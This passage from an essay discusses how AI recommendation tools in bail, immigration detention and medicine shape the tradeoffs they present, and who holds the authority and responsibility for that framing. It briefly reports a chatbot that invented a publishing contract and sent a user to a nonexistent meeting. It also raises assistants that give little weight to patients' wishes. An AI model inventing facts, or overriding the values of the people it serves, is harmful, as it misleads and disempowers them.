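The follow rate is a poor way to sort these cases. It is highest in the firefighting game, where nobody had a reason to object, and fairly low in Kentucky, where the recommendation clearly changed what judges did.

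The other three tests work best together. Presenting a tradeoff comes closest to deciding it when a fair alternative would change the choice, the person can't revise the presentation, and the tool has supplied value judgments. ICE's tool matches this description most closely, especially for detainees. The match is weaker for officers, who could still release people, and some of the fall in releases had other causes. Kentucky's legislature supplied a value judgment that had a large effect, but it did so in a public law, and judges often departed from it. The language models also supply value judgments, but whether they decide the tradeoff depends on how many patients follow their advice.

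In the jail and loan experiment, even a plain percentage may have changed how much people cared about risk. This suggests that facts can't always be separated from values, so a designer who promises to supply "only facts" may still change the user's values.

### Does influence give a right to set the goals?

Whether a tool settles a tradeoff is a separate question from whether its maker was entitled to settle it. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the most developed answer to the second question. Lazar applies the term to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Small effects can add up to great power if they reach enough people. For example, someone who could shift each voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a percent might decide the election.

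Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to justify such power, because being subject to it is already at odds with people's freedom, equality and collective control over the rules they live under. In Lazar's account, the power must serve justified ends (the "what" standard), follow proper procedures, such as giving people an explanation and a chance to object ("how"), and belong to someone with the authority to use it ("who").

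Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would identify people who had been near an infected person. To work properly, the apps had to use a Bluetooth system from Apple and Google, whose privacy protections prevented it from supporting manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that two companies chose the balance between privacy and public health, perhaps correctly, when the decision belonged to democratic governments. The case closely resembles the budget vote because governments could refuse the companies' system, but would then be left with an app that worked badly.

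Kentucky's recommendation does well on the "who" standard because an elected legislature chose the cutoff. ICE had legal authority over its own software but does badly on "how", because detainees couldn't see their ratings or the recommendation, so they couldn't challenge them. A chat assistant that gives little weight to a patient's wishes might do badly on "who" even if its advice were medically excellent.

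In discussing Lazar's views on digital platforms, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* raises the objection that people consent to this power by using the product. Someone who dislikes a platform can leave it. This objection has some force for a manager who picks a chat assistant from several, but almost none for a detainee or a loan applicant, who never chose the tool.

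In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) thinks the problem begins earlier. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person, are hard to reverse and mean giving up another possible life. People who drift, by contrast, end up committed through many small steps. Ji argues that AI tools can make drifting look like opting. For example, a student might follow a ranked list of careers, apply where the software predicts success, and appear to have chosen a profession without ever asking whether it was worth wanting.

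The tests above assume that a patient already has a preference, which a presentation can respect or distort. Ji's most important point is that some experiences change what people care about, so a person deciding whether to have a child or abandon a career may have no settled values for a tool to discover. In that case, no presentation can be faithful to their values, and a confident recommendation misrepresents the situation. Ji wants such tools to state what they can't predict and which values they assume.

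The argument is harder to accept as a claim about how common the problem is. Ji offers no measurements and holds that the illusion can occur even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure, so it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the claim. The opening example is about a security guard in China whose chatbot invented a publishing contract for his poems and sent him to a meeting that never happened. The harm there came from false information, which can be condemned without a theory of choice. Ji also accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people want. The claim that AI does this faster and with less room for revision is plausible, but it needs testing.

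The defense of framing starts from Lazar's concession that there is no neutral way to present information. If somebody has to rank the treatments, it may as well be somebody who understands them. Gerdes makes this case in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* with the example of XDECIDE, a tool for cancer treatment. The software ranks treatments, human specialists discuss them, and the patient and oncologist then receive a report and can each suggest a preferred option. Critics say that a ranking made without the patient's values threatens the patient's autonomy. Gerdes answers that too much information also threatens it. A patient with an unordered list of four treatments would need at least three comparisons to find the best one, and six to compare every pair, at a time when they may be frightened and ill.

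Romer and Rosenthal point out that an agenda setter in a vote may push spending too high but always produces a decision, which open competition sometimes fails to do. A tool that refused to rank anything could similarly leave people without a decision.

These are good reasons to have a ranking, but they don't show that the ranker is entitled to choose the goals. Gerdes suggests that an expert ranking can reflect what a rational person would consider in their best interest. But two rational patients can value a month with side effects differently, one at 0.5 of a healthy month and the other at 0.9, and they should then choose different treatments. Specialists are trained to estimate how long each patient is likely to live, but that training doesn't qualify them to decide which of these values is correct.

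The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Expertise can justify letting experts make predictions and remove options that nobody would want. When the gains and losses fall on one person, that person should decide how to weigh them, and experts can offer a default as long as it is visible and easy to change. When they fall on other people, as with donated organs or pretrial release, neither the expert nor the user has a special claim to decide how to weigh them, so the weights need a public decision, like the one Kentucky's legislature made.

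### Who answers for the framing

The maker of a tool, the organization that deploys it, and the person who uses it each control different parts of how a tradeoff is presented. It would be sensible to hold each responsible for what they could have changed.

The maker usually controls the scoring rule, the default weights and the options that the software can represent, but it may not have chosen all of these deliberately. Language models' preferences may come from their training text, and it sounds strange to say that a company decided something it didn't know about. Lazar allows that a system which learns beyond its designers' effective control may exercise power itself. But a system can't pay compensation or give a court an explanation that settles who was at fault. A company that sells medical advice to millions of people can test which values its model favors, as outside researchers have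 done, and should be held accountable if it doesn't.

The organization that deploys a tool decides how its recommendations are used. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations are default assignments, and employees have to justify any departure. The software is the same in both, so the employer is responsible for the difference in control. Organizations also affect control through the cutoffs and workloads they set. A hospital that gives doctors a few minutes per patient has chosen to let the tool decide more often, regardless of its policy on human oversight.

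Users should answer for the discretion they really have. A judge who knows the alternatives and can override a recommendation in one sentence is responsible for following it. Removing that responsibility could make the problem worse. Albright thinks recommendations work partly by reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes, and a rule that placed all the blame on the toolmaker would reduce them further. But it is unfair to blame users for ignoring an option they had no reason to know about.

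Dividing responsibility this way requires a record of what the person saw. Ji proposes keeping lasting records of the assumptions and values behind a recommendation, and giving people chances to revisit the decision and return to options the tool steered them away from. Suppose the patient with the painful knee has surgery, does badly, and later learns that exercise might have worked. If the software could never have suggested exercise, its maker should explain why. If the clinic switched that option off because it doesn't employ a physiotherapist, the clinic should explain. If exercise was on the doctor's screen and the doctor didn't mention it, the explanation should come from the doctor.
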